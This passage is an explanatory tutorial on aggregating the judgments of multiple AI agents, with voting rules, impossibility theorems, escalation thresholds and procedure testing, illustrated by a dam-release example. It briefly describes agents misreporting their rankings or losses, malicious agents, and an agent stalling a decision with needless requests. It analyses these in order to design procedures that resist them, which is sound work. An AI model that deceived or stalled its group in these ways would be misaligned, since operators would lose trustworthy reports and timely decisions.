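The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff removes Z because it has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs drops the weakest majority in the cycle, which is X's one-vote lead over Y, so Y wins. Each option wins under one of the three rules, so the operator should choose a rule before seeing the votes.

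### What Arrow's theorem does not cover

Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two options, so his theorem does not rule out using it for the original vote between releasing and holding. The theorem also applies only to methods that start from rankings.

*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) shows that rankings omit how strongly agents prefer one action to another. In its example, Alice's expected utilities for three actions are 1, 0 and x, and Bob's are 0, 1 and x. The third action seems the group's worst if x is close to 0 and its best if x is close to 1. But neither agent's ranking changes as x varies between 0 and 1, so Arrow's independence condition requires the same group ranking throughout. Similarly, if B's loss from a half release in the dam example were 0.15 instead of 0.225, no agent's ranking would change, but the half release would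 have the lowest average loss, at 0.282.

Using numbers avoids Arrow's result only if the group can compare them between agents. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if each agent's utilities have their own arbitrary scale. Credences don't have this problem, because a probability of 0.30 is on the same scale for every agent. Brandl puts utilities on a common scale by setting each agent's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, then adds up the utilities and averages the beliefs. He proves this is the only method that meets six conditions, including equal treatment and a weaker form of independence. The method assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally for every agent, which an operator may have reason to doubt.

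*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) finds that most groups of language models decide by majority vote, a judge or consensus. It infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal decision process exists. That inference is too strong for the tasks in the review, where each question has a right answer and the operator wants accuracy, not a fair compromise between preferences. If the agents are independent and their accuracies are known, weighting each agent's vote by the log-odds that it is correct is optimal.

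### Agents with a stake in the outcome

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from the agents' rankings when at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one agent always gets its favourite, or some agent can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its ranking.

Averages have a similar weakness. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, so the average is 5. By reporting 0, the first person lowers the average to 4, which is closer to 3. At the dam, the group releases because the average credence of agents A to D, 0.375, exceeds their average loss from release, 0.35. If C reported a loss of 0.60 instead of 0.40, the average loss would rise to 0.40 and the group would hold, as C wants.

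The median resists this kind of exaggeration. In the rating example it stays at 6, and in the dam example it stays at 0.40 whether or not C is honest. The group would then hold in either case, so choosing the median affects what the group does. The median resists exaggeration because each agent wants the result to be as close as possible to its own number, whereas Gibbard and Satterthwaite allowed agents to have any preferences.

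The theorem matters when agents care which option wins. An agent has a reason to misreport if it represents the farmers or gains reputation whenever the group follows its advice, while an adviser with no stake has none. A rule that resists misreporting removes the reward for lying, but it does not stop a Byzantine agent that lies anyway or repair E's rain feed.

### The discursive dilemma

Majority votes can be inconsistent with one another even when every question is yes-or-no. Suppose the operator will release water if and only if heavy rain will fall tonight (P) and the reservoir is too full to absorb it (Q).

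| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. It belongs to judgment aggregation, which *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014) describes as the theory of combining opinions about logically connected issues.

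Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Caminada and Pigozzi, in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, set out the theorem. If the questions include at least two separate claims and a suitable combination of them, such as "P and Q", no method can do all of the following:

- accept every combination of consistent individual judgements
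- always return a complete and consistent group judgement
- treat all agents alike
- decide every claim by the same rule, using only the agents' judgements of that claim

Later versions replace equal treatment with the weaker requirement that no agent is a dictator. The operator therefore usually gives up the last condition and lets some claims settle others. In premise-based voting, the agents vote on P and Q separately, and the operator derives the conclusion from the results, which here leads to release. In conclusion-based voting, the agents vote only on "P and Q", and the operator holds the release.

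Neither method is more accurate in every case. Suppose three independent agents are each right about each premise 70% of the time. The table shows how often each method reaches the right conclusion:

| What is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both P and Q | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of them | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Premise-based voting misses fewer necessary releases than conclusion-based voting but causes more unnecessary ones. When both premises are true, each agent accepts both only 49% of the time, so adding agents makes conclusion-based voting more likely to miss a necessary release. Adding agents also makes the majority on each premise more reliable, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If overtopping is much worse than an unnecessary release, the operator should have the agents vote on the premises.

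Premise-based voting can also reach a conclusion that every agent rejects. Suppose a release requires three premises to be true, and each of three agents rejects a different one. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the operator releases, although all three agents think the conclusion is false. An agent can also gain by misreporting its views. In the original example, agent 2 can get the result it wants by pretending to reject P.

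Asking for probabilities avoids the contradiction. If the agents in the table are certain of their answers, linear pooling gives probabilities of 2/3 for P, 2/3 for Q and 1/3 for "P and Q", which are consistent. The dilemma appears only when the operator turns each probability into a yes or a no, so it is better to compare the probability of "P and Q" directly with the loss from release.

### Votes on a graph of arguments

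The same problem arises when agents vote on the arguments in a graph. Each agent labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. A labelling is legal if an argument is accepted exactly when all its attackers are rejected, and rejected exactly when at least one attacker is accepted. A graph can have several legal labellings, so agents can disagree without making a logical mistake.

In 2010 Iyad Rahwan and Fernando Tohmé analysed the most obvious method, argument-wise plurality, which gives each argument the label with the most votes. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, extended that work, with Rahwan and Tohmé among the authors. They prove that the method treats agents alike and respects unanimity, but can return an illegal labelling. Suppose two warnings attack the argument that it is safe to hold, and each warning has a counterargument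 that some agents accept:

| | Heavy rain is coming | The river is rising fast | It is safe to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Agent 2 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Agent 3 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Plurality | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The group rejects the claim that holding is safe, even though it has rejected both reasons for doubting it. Argument-wise plurality still guarantees that the group never accepts two arguments that attack each other. It also always returns a legal labelling if each argument has at most one attacker that could be undecided, as in the chain of three arguments about the stopped rain feed.

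Awad and colleagues also prove that other methods cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose two agents believe that a storm will arrive before midnight and two believe that it will arrive after midnight. These arguments attack each other, and both attack the argument that the night will stay dry. All four agents reject the dry night. If the method treats agents and arguments alike, the two storm arguments must get the same label:

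- The group cannot accept both, because they attack each other.
- It cannot reject both, because a rejected argument needs an accepted attacker.
- If it is undecided about both, it must also be undecided about the dry night, although every agent rejects it.

So for any even number of agents, there are some graphs on which no method can always return a legal labelling while also treating agents alike, respecting unanimity and deciding each argument by the same rule from the votes on that argument alone. A similar theorem covers groups whose size is a multiple of three, even when no vote is tied. Neither theorem covers five agents, but argument-wise plurality still fails with five if two agents vote like agent 1 in the table, two like agent 2 and one like agent 3.

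Caminada and Pigozzi drop the requirement to decide each argument separately. They want every member to be able to defend the group's decision without arguing against its own beliefs, so the group may never accept an argument that a member rejects, or reject one that a member accepts. They propose three methods that meet this condition. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) describes their stages. The sceptical method first accepts or rejects an argument only if all members do, and leaves the rest undecided. The credulous and super credulous methods also accept an argument if some members accept it and the others are undecided, and reject arguments by the same rule. Further stages then restore consistency.

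In the storm example, the sceptical method first rejects the dry night, then withdraws that judgement because the group has accepted neither storm argument. The result is consistent but leaves the group undecided about everything. A jury might accept such an outcome, but the dam's operator still has to open the gates or leave them closed.

Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*, examined the three methods when agents want the group's labelling to be close to their own. Under all three, an agent can gain by misreporting its labelling, for nearly every measure of closeness. With the sceptical method, however, a lie that helps the liar also gives the other agents a better result.

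### Comparing the methods

| Method | Equal treatment of agents | Respect for unanimity | Logical consistency | Resistance to misreporting | Resistance to copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Yes | Yes, on each question | No | Only with two options | No |
| Reputation weighting | No | Yes, unless weights are negative | No | No | Partial |
| Argument weighing | Yes, if scores ignore the author | No | Yes, with accept-or-reject rules | Partial | Yes, if the operator merges repeats |
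| Utility averaging | Depends on the scale | Not always | Yes | No | No |

Majority voting gives every agent one vote, while reputation weighting is designed to give agents unequal weight. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic equality is the right standard for AI, since some evaluators may have more experience and others may not judge independently. An argument graph treats agents alike if an argument's score does not depend on who proposed it. Utility averaging gave A and E twice the weight of the others because the loss from release was set to 1, even though the method appears to treat agents alike.

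A majority vote follows any unanimous preference, and so does a weighted vote with positive weights. With negative log-odds weights, a unanimous vote to release could count as a vote to hold. An argument graph can overrule all five agents if their shared conclusion rests on a reading that turns out to be false. Averaging beliefs and values separately can also overrule them, as in Mongin's cases where people agree for opposite reasons. In both cases, the operator may have good reason to overrule the agents.

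Weighting votes by reputation does not necessarily remove cycles. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 3 and 2, any two of them outweigh the third, so the cycle over the three releases remains. The cycle disappears only if one agent outweighs the other two together, and that agent then decides every vote, as D did with its 90% record. Utility averaging cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each option a single number.

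Argument weighing can be consistent because it uses information that voting rules exclude. The links in the graph let the verdict on one argument depend on the verdict on another. This guarantees consistency under Dung's grounded extension but not under graded scores, because "release" and "hold" could both score above 0.5 if each has its own graph.

An agent in a majority vote never gains by voting against its preference when there are two options, but Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies when there are three or more. Reputation gives agents another reason to misreport if they gain influence by matching the majority. In an argument graph, other agents can check a false sensor reading, but an agent can still hide an inconvenient argument or exaggerate an argument's strength. Utility averaging rewards exaggeration directly, as when C falsely reported a loss of 0.60.

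### Copied options and copied agents

Copying favours whoever can create the most agents. With the original five reports, holding wins by three votes to two. If someone adds two copies of A, releasing wins by four to three. The copies also lower the average loss from release. Limits on newcomers and caps like MiniRep's partly protect reputation weighting. Merging repeated arguments protects a graph. The sceptical method ignores duplicate labellings, but a single new agent that disagrees about everything can cause it to leave the whole graph undecided.

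Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Independence of clones, a condition Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, concerns copied options instead. Options are clones if every voter ranks them next to one another. The condition requires that adding a clone not change whether one of the other options wins.

Under simple voting rules, splitting one option into two can change the winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

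Clones can also help an option under the Borda count. Suppose three agents prefer to release and two prefer to hold, so releasing wins by 3 points to 2. Someone then adds the option "hold and send a report at midnight", which all five agents rank just below "hold". Releasing now has 6 points, holding 7 and the new option 2, so holding wins, although no agent has changed its preference between releasing and holding.

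Ranked pairs is independent of clones. It would still choose to release here, because a majority prefers releasing to each of the other two options. But no rule of this kind protects against copied agents, so ranked pairs would count three copies of A as three voters.

### Whether discussion can remove cycles

Cycles do not arise if the agents' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the operator can place the options along a line so that each agent has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of agents, the middle agent's favourite then beats every other option in a majority vote, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948.

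At the dam, the options have a natural order from holding to a half release to a full release. A's and B's preferences are single-peaked in this order, but C ranks the half release last because it expects a half release to fail. Suppose the agents discuss past storms, and C lowers its estimate of how often the dam would still overtop after a half release from 70% to 50%. C's loss from a half release falls to 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.375, so C now ranks it between holding and a full release. All three agents' preferences are now single-peaked, and although their favourites still differ, the cycle is gone because the half release beats both other options by two votes to one.

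In 2013, List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported evidence of this effect among people. They studied deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens reads about an issue, discusses it and questions experts. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. That share tended to rise after discussion, especially on issues that had received little public attention.

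The debate experiments with language models described earlier measured accuracy, agreement or lost facts, so they do not show whether AI agents respond the same way. A direct test would have agents rank at least three options before and after a discussion, and compare the share of rankings that fit one line. It would also have to account for conformity, because if every agent copies the majority's ranking, their preferences become single-peaked even if they have learned nothing about the options.

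### Social choice in AI alignment

Conitzer and colleagues argue for applying social choice to disagreement among the people who train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers they prefer. The usual method assumes that all the comparisons reflect a single underlying standard plus some noise. If people have different values, the training still combines their preferences, but by a rule that nobody has openly chosen.

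Conitzer and colleagues propose having several people rank the same answers and combining the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict individual people's ratings, then simulate a vote by a representative population. The rankings could also be based on different ethical principles, one ranking per principle, much like the judgments of agents that consider a case from different perspectives. Conitzer and colleagues expect such methods to be fairer and more widely accepted, but they present this as a research agenda, not an experimental result.

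*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work that supports part of this case. If the developers know how often people prefer each answer to every other, and the reward model can give each answer any score, the standard training method ranks answers by their Borda scores. The method therefore shares the Borda count's weakness to clones, which matters because a language model can easily produce many versions of one answer. One remedy gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but someone still has to define "close".

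The survey also identifies two ways in which training differs from an ordinary election. The reward model must judge answers that nobody has rated, and developers care about the trained model's behaviour, not the scores. The need to generalise can even make a reward model violate unanimity, which requires it to score one answer above another when every agent prefers it. Suppose every agent prefers releasing 1 unit of water to releasing none, and releasing none to releasing 10. A very simple reward model scores each option by multiplying the amount of water by a single number, which is set in training. Two of the three pairwise comparisons favour less water, and the amounts in those two differ by more, so training makes the number negative. The reward model then scores releasing none above releasing 1 unit, although every agent prefers the opposite. Halpern and colleagues describe a general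 theorem of this kind for reward models that add up fixed features of an answer.

Maximal lotteries are one way to handle cycles. They choose an option at random, with probabilities that no other option or mixture of options can beat on average. In the cycle at the dam, each option would get a probability of one third. Choosing at random could be reasonable for a chatbot that answers a contested question many times, but it would be hard to defend for a single decision to flood someone's fields.

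They also report that comparisons can hide how strongly people feel. If each person compares only one pair of answers, an even split could mean that nobody cares or that two opposing groups care intensely. Under some assumptions, a second comparison from each person is enough to tell these cases apart. The dam's operator can ask the agents for more than comparisons, and each agent's loss from release already shows how much it minds.

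## Deciding whether to act, gather evidence or ask a human

An operator who uses a vote or an average to get the group's judgement must still decide how much agreement to require before acting on it. A simple majority is the usual choice, but it may be a poor one when one kind of mistake is much more harmful or likely than the other.

### How costs set the voting threshold

Suppose the five agents vote on the claim that no heavy rain will fall tonight, and the operator holds the water if enough of them approve it. Accepting a false claim leads to an overtopping, and rejecting a true one leads to an unnecessary release. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measure the expected loss from such a rule as

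share of true claims rejected + κ × share of false claims accepted.

The number κ reflects how common false claims are and how costly each mistake is:

κ = (chance the claim is false × cost of accepting a false claim) / (chance it is true × cost of rejecting a true one).

For agents A to D, the average loss from release is 0.35. Compared with the right decision, accepting a false claim therefore adds 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 to the loss, and rejecting a true claim adds 0.35. κ is 1 if the chance of heavy rain before the vote is 35%, and about 4 if a storm warning has already raised that chance to 68%.

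The table assumes that each agent approves 80% of true claims and 25% of false ones, and that the agents' errors are independent:

| Approvals needed | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Loss if κ = 1 | Loss if κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

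A majority is best when κ is 1, but the operator should require four approvals when κ is 4.

Shared errors can move the threshold again. In Li and Hai's one-factor model, each agent has a hidden score

Z = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) ε,

where W is the same for every agent and ε is the agent's own noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. An agent approves the claim if Z is at most Φ⁻¹(p), where p is its usual approval rate. Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' hidden scores.

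With ρ = 0.5, requiring four approvals lets through 10.3% of false claims instead of 1.6%. When κ is 4, the loss is 0.68 with four required approvals and 0.64 with five, so the operator should require unanimity. This advice can fail if the agents' errors are more correlated on false claims than on true ones, for example because a frozen feed makes every agent approve. Unanimous approval could then be weaker evidence than a split vote.

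### Twenty-eight models on four tasks

Li and Hai tested the model on 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The language models checked claims against evidence, looked for planted arithmetic errors in solutions, reviewed programs that sometimes contained a bug, and separated true answers from popular misconceptions. The average ρ was 0.84 for repeated answers from one model and about 0.6 for answers from open models in different families.

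The researchers used half the items to estimate each model's approval rates and correlations, and the other half to measure the loss. They tried five values of κ from 0.25 to 4 and multiplied the losses by 100:

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Threshold that reflects costs but assumes independent errors | 52.50 |
| Threshold that reflects costs and shared errors | 50.77 |

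The total saving was 15.7%, and more than four fifths of it came from taking the costs into account. Modelling the shared errors changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but saved only a little more. An operator with little time should therefore estimate the costs first.

Li and Hai also derive a limit on how much large groups can reduce error, like the one that Turkmen and colleagues found. They estimate that if each agent is right 80% of the time, an infinitely large majority vote would still have 21% to 90% of a single agent's error rate for most of the correlations they measured between open models from different families.

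The test items came from the same four sets as the items used for estimation, so the savings may be smaller on a new kind of claim. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule before applying it to new cases. Past nights with known rainfall would work as trusted examples at the dam.

### When a review is worth its cost

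*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) proves that requiring more votes for an answer can never increase the share of questions a group of agents answers correctly. A higher threshold can only make the group decline to answer more often, and someone else must then decide those cases.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when to pass a case to a human. Escalate if

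chance of error × cost of an error > cost of review.

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 10, the group should act alone only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. At a 15% chance of error, acting has an expected cost of 15, which is more than the cost of a review, so the operator should escalate.

The rule assumes that the human always finds the right answer. *READY or Not* (2026) instead treats human review as part of the system, with its own reliability and cost. If the reviewer in the example were wrong 5% of the time, review would reduce the expected loss by (0.15 − 0.05) × 100 = 10, which equals the cost of review, so a less accurate reviewer would not be worth asking.

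Language models do not apply this rule reliably on their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which each model switched from escalating to acting. The switch came at 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and two models tended to escalate at any accuracy.

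Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. A small Qwen model trained to calculate the expected costs got nearly 100% right, but only about 84% when the researchers no longer supplied the accuracy figure. The arithmetic is therefore easy to fix, and ordinary software could do it, but estimating the chance of error is harder.

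### Do groups know when they are likely to be wrong?

A group's own confidence is often a poor estimate of its accuracy. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a method that weights models without knowing the right answers. The method's average confidence was 99.1%, but only 76.9% of its answers were right. If it had escalated every question where its confidence was below 90%, it would have escalated fewer than one in ten, although it got nearly one in four wrong.

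Debate can make overconfidence worse. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the agents' confidence rose by 5.5 points during discussions that ended in a right answer and by 10.5 points, to about 90%, during those that ended in a wrong one.

Agreement has similar weaknesses. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from models that answered each of a set of hard science and mathematics questions 50 times. Accuracy tended to rise with agreement, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so this rate may not apply to current ones.

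Different models can also repeat one another's confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of a text-scoring model's most confident errors. When three language models scored the same texts, their median repeated the wrong score 73 times. A panel may therefore miss the errors an operator would most want it to catch, although this sample does not show how often the judges fail on ordinary cases.

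Calibrating scores on cases with known answers gives better results. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude judged whether database queries were correct. After calibration, a right query scored higher than a wrong one 82% of the time, and the combined score differed from the actual success rate by about 3 percentage points on average. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.43, so each added information the other lacked.

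Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use known answers to set a cut-off for escalation:

1. Run the group on past questions with known answers, and record the average probability it gave to each right answer.
2. Set a cut-off that about 95% of those probabilities meet or exceed.
3. For a new question, list every answer whose probability meets the cut-off.
4. Act if the list contains one answer. If it contains several or none, ask a human.

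If the cut-off is 0.10 and the group gives three answers probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, the reviewer gets a list of the first two. The right answer will be on the list at least 95% of the time on average, if new questions resemble the old ones. When a list has only one answer, that answer may be right less often than this.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on 4,158 multiple-choice questions. The models disagreed at first on 1,963, and after three rounds of debate, 24% of these had ended in a unanimous wrong answer. The table covers all the questions with a unanimous final answer:

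| Rule for escalating | Wrong answers sent to a human | Right answers sent to a human |
|---|---|---|
| More than one answer on the list | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top answer below 95% probability | 79.4% | 26.8% |

The list catches about 15 more wrong answers than the simpler rule but also sends about 175 more right ones to a human. If we assign a loss of 100 to an error and 10 to a review, the simpler rule has a slightly lower total loss. The list's advantage is that it gives the reviewer specific alternatives to compare.

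### What another forecast is worth

Even an experienced engineer at the dam cannot know whether heavy rain will fall. Asking the engineer for a review is worthwhile only if the engineer can add information, find a fault or settle a question about values. The operator can work out how much a better forecast would be worth before asking for one.

Without E, releasing has an expected loss of 0.35 and holding 0.375. If the operator had a perfect forecast, they would release only on nights when heavy rain was coming:

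- expected loss with a perfect forecast = 0.375 × 0.35 = 0.131
- value of the forecast = 0.35 − 0.131 = 0.219

The operator should not get a forecast if obtaining it and waiting for it would add more than 0.219 to the expected loss. New evidence is most valuable when a decision is close, because it can easily change the choice, and here the expected losses from releasing and holding differ by only 0.025.

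A real forecast is worth less than a perfect one. Suppose a new radar image predicts correctly 80% of the time, whether or not heavy rain is coming. If it predicts rain, the chance of heavy rain rises to 71% and the operator releases. If it predicts a dry night, the chance falls to 13% and the operator holds. The image reduces the expected loss from 0.35 to 0.224, so it is worth 0.126. A forecast that was right only 52% of the time would be worth nothing, since the operator would release in either case.

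Waiting is also risky. If a quarter of heavy storms would arrive before the image, the chance of overtopping during the wait is 0.375 × 0.25 = 9.4%, and the image is worth only 0.078. If about two thirds would arrive first, the operator should release immediately.

### Why more evidence may not settle a value dispute

The radar image in this example would bring agents A to D to the same decision, although their values would still differ.

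In other disputes, no forecast can help. Suppose heavy rain is certain and the operator must choose between an east channel, which floods farmland, and a west channel, which floods a bird reserve. A thinks the reserve matters more and C thinks the farmland does. They agree about what each choice would cause, so a better weather model would not resolve their disagreement.

A common measure of a group's uncertainty can mistake conflicting values for missing knowledge. It splits the total into the agents' average uncertainty and the disagreement between them, and treats the disagreement as ignorance that better models could remove. If A is certain that the operator should use the east channel and C is certain that it should be the west, the measure gives one bit of uncertainty and attributes all of it to ignorance. *Knowing When to Escalate* points out that the measure uses only the agents'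 answers, so it gives the same result whether the agents lack knowledge or have conflicting values. If their values conflict, someone has to decide which ones take priority.

### Acting while the agents still disagree

The substitution test or the four-state screen may tell the operator that a dispute is about values, but a decision may still be due tonight. Suppose agents A to D accept a 37.5% chance of heavy rain. A half release would do half the damage, and they agree that heavy rain would still overtop the dam 30% of the time after one. An agent's regret is how much worse an option is for it than its own favourite:

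| Option | Expected loss for A | Expected loss for B, C and D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.088 |
| Half release | 0.213 | 0.313 | 0.013 |
| Hold | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.175 |

The half release is a good compromise here because B, C and D like it best and A loses little by accepting it. But a middle option can combine the disadvantages of both extremes. If heavy rain would overtop the dam half the time after a half release, every agent would prefer one of the other options.

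Minimising the largest regret, an approach from decision theory, also selects the half release. It protects an agent from a very bad result even if the majority favours that result. But like averaging the agents' losses, it depends on a common scale and rewards exaggeration. Regret also depends on which options are listed, so removing the half release would reduce the largest regret for a full release from 0.088 to 0.025.

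A reversible first step gives the operator more time to decide. The operator could open the gates for an hour and close them if the radar clears. If damage grows evenly over an eight-hour release, that hour causes damage of about 0.35/8 = 0.044. The figure would be higher if the first water did most of the damage. No step is completely reversible, since released water does not come back, but an overtopping could be much harder to undo.

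A veto lets one agent block an option. It can protect people from a harm that a majority would accept, such as flooding an occupied campsite. But if A vetoed holding and C vetoed every release, the operator would have no option left. A single malfunctioning agent could also block any decision. The operator should limit vetoes to harms listed in advance and require evidence that the harm is likely.

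The reason to ask a human is that a person or public body may have the authority to choose on behalf of those affected. Escalation takes the reviewer's time, and the reviewer may know no more than the agents do about the right value of farmland. The reviewer should see the shared credence, each agent's loss from release and the options still available. A reviewer told only "three to one for holding" would not know how much A objects or why.

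The gates stay closed while everyone waits for an answer, so delay gives B and C the result they want. It protects the farmers but leaves people below the dam to bear the risk. An agent that prefers holding has a reason to ask for another forecast or reopen the argument. To prevent this, the operator should set a deadline, after which the fallback rule chosen before the discussion applies, and that rule doesn't have to favour holding.

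### Testing the whole procedure

Each part of the procedure may work alone and still fail in combination. Before using it for real decisions, the operator can run it on records of past nights and make five changes, one at a time:

| Change | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Freeze one agent's rain feed | The procedure excludes that agent's credence but keeps its values |
| Duplicate an agent | The decision stays the same |
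| Remove an agent | If the decision changes, the operator checks that agent's report before acting |
| Set the loss from release to 1 instead of the loss from overtopping | The decision stays the same, or the record says that it depends on the scale |
| Plant a correct minority by giving one agent a newer radar image | The procedure finds the image and uses it |

Plain averaging fails the duplication test. With agents A to D, the group would release, but adding a copy of B changes the averages to 0.35 for rain and 0.36 for the loss from release, so the group would hold. Removing D from the original four would also change the decision to hold, with averages of 0.30 for rain and 0.333 for the loss.

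Fault tests need a comparison with fault-free runs. *SSCBench* (2026) injects a fault into a task only if the agent first solved the same task without it, so an ordinary failure does not count as an effect of the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) pairs faulty runs with fault-free ones and covers ten types of fault in five multi-agent systems. The operator should likewise test more than frozen feeds, since checking the time of the last reading would catch frozen feeds but few other faults.

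Tests of how a procedure handles a dissenting minority should include cases where the minority is wrong as well as cases where it is right. Otherwise, a procedure that always followed the lone dissenter would pass. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found that when three models split two to one after a debate, the dissenter was right 25.5% of the time. They trained a small classifier to decide when to overturn the majority, and allowed it to overturn at most 5% of right majorities. Of the changes it made that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, 81.2% were corrections. A language model that judged the same debates did more harm than good. The researchers tuned the classifier separately for each dataset, so it may do worse on a new task.

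The operator should count gains and losses separately. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) gives an example with 200 questions in which debate corrected five wrong majorities and overturned six right ones. A safeguard that prevented all six losses but also blocked the five corrections would add only one correct answer overall.

A system that excludes malicious agents may also exclude honest ones. *DART* (2026) separately measures how quickly a system isolates attackers and how often it isolates honest agents, in a test with 19 honest agents and three malicious ones. The system isolated a persistent attacker after two rounds, but attackers that also did honest work lasted longer.

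A single accuracy figure can hide the harm to honest dissenters. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents face a hard question, and 50 of them are malfunctioning while 190 are honest dissenters. A procedure that excludes 45 of the malfunctioning agents and 19 of the honest dissenters classifies 97.6% of all agents correctly. The operator should instead report that it caught 90% of faults and excluded 10% of honest dissenters.

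At the dam, a rule that excluded any credence more than 0.25 from the median would catch E, but it would also exclude D, and the group would hold instead of releasing. D is further from the median than E, so any cut-off of this kind that excludes E also excludes D.

The test also needs enough honest dissenters. If the procedure excludes none of 20, the true exclusion rate could still be as high as 14%. If it excludes none of 100, that limit falls to about 3%. The operator should report separate rates for agents that dissent about facts and agents that dissent about values. Excluding an agent's values because they are unusual should count as a failure even when the final decision turns out well.
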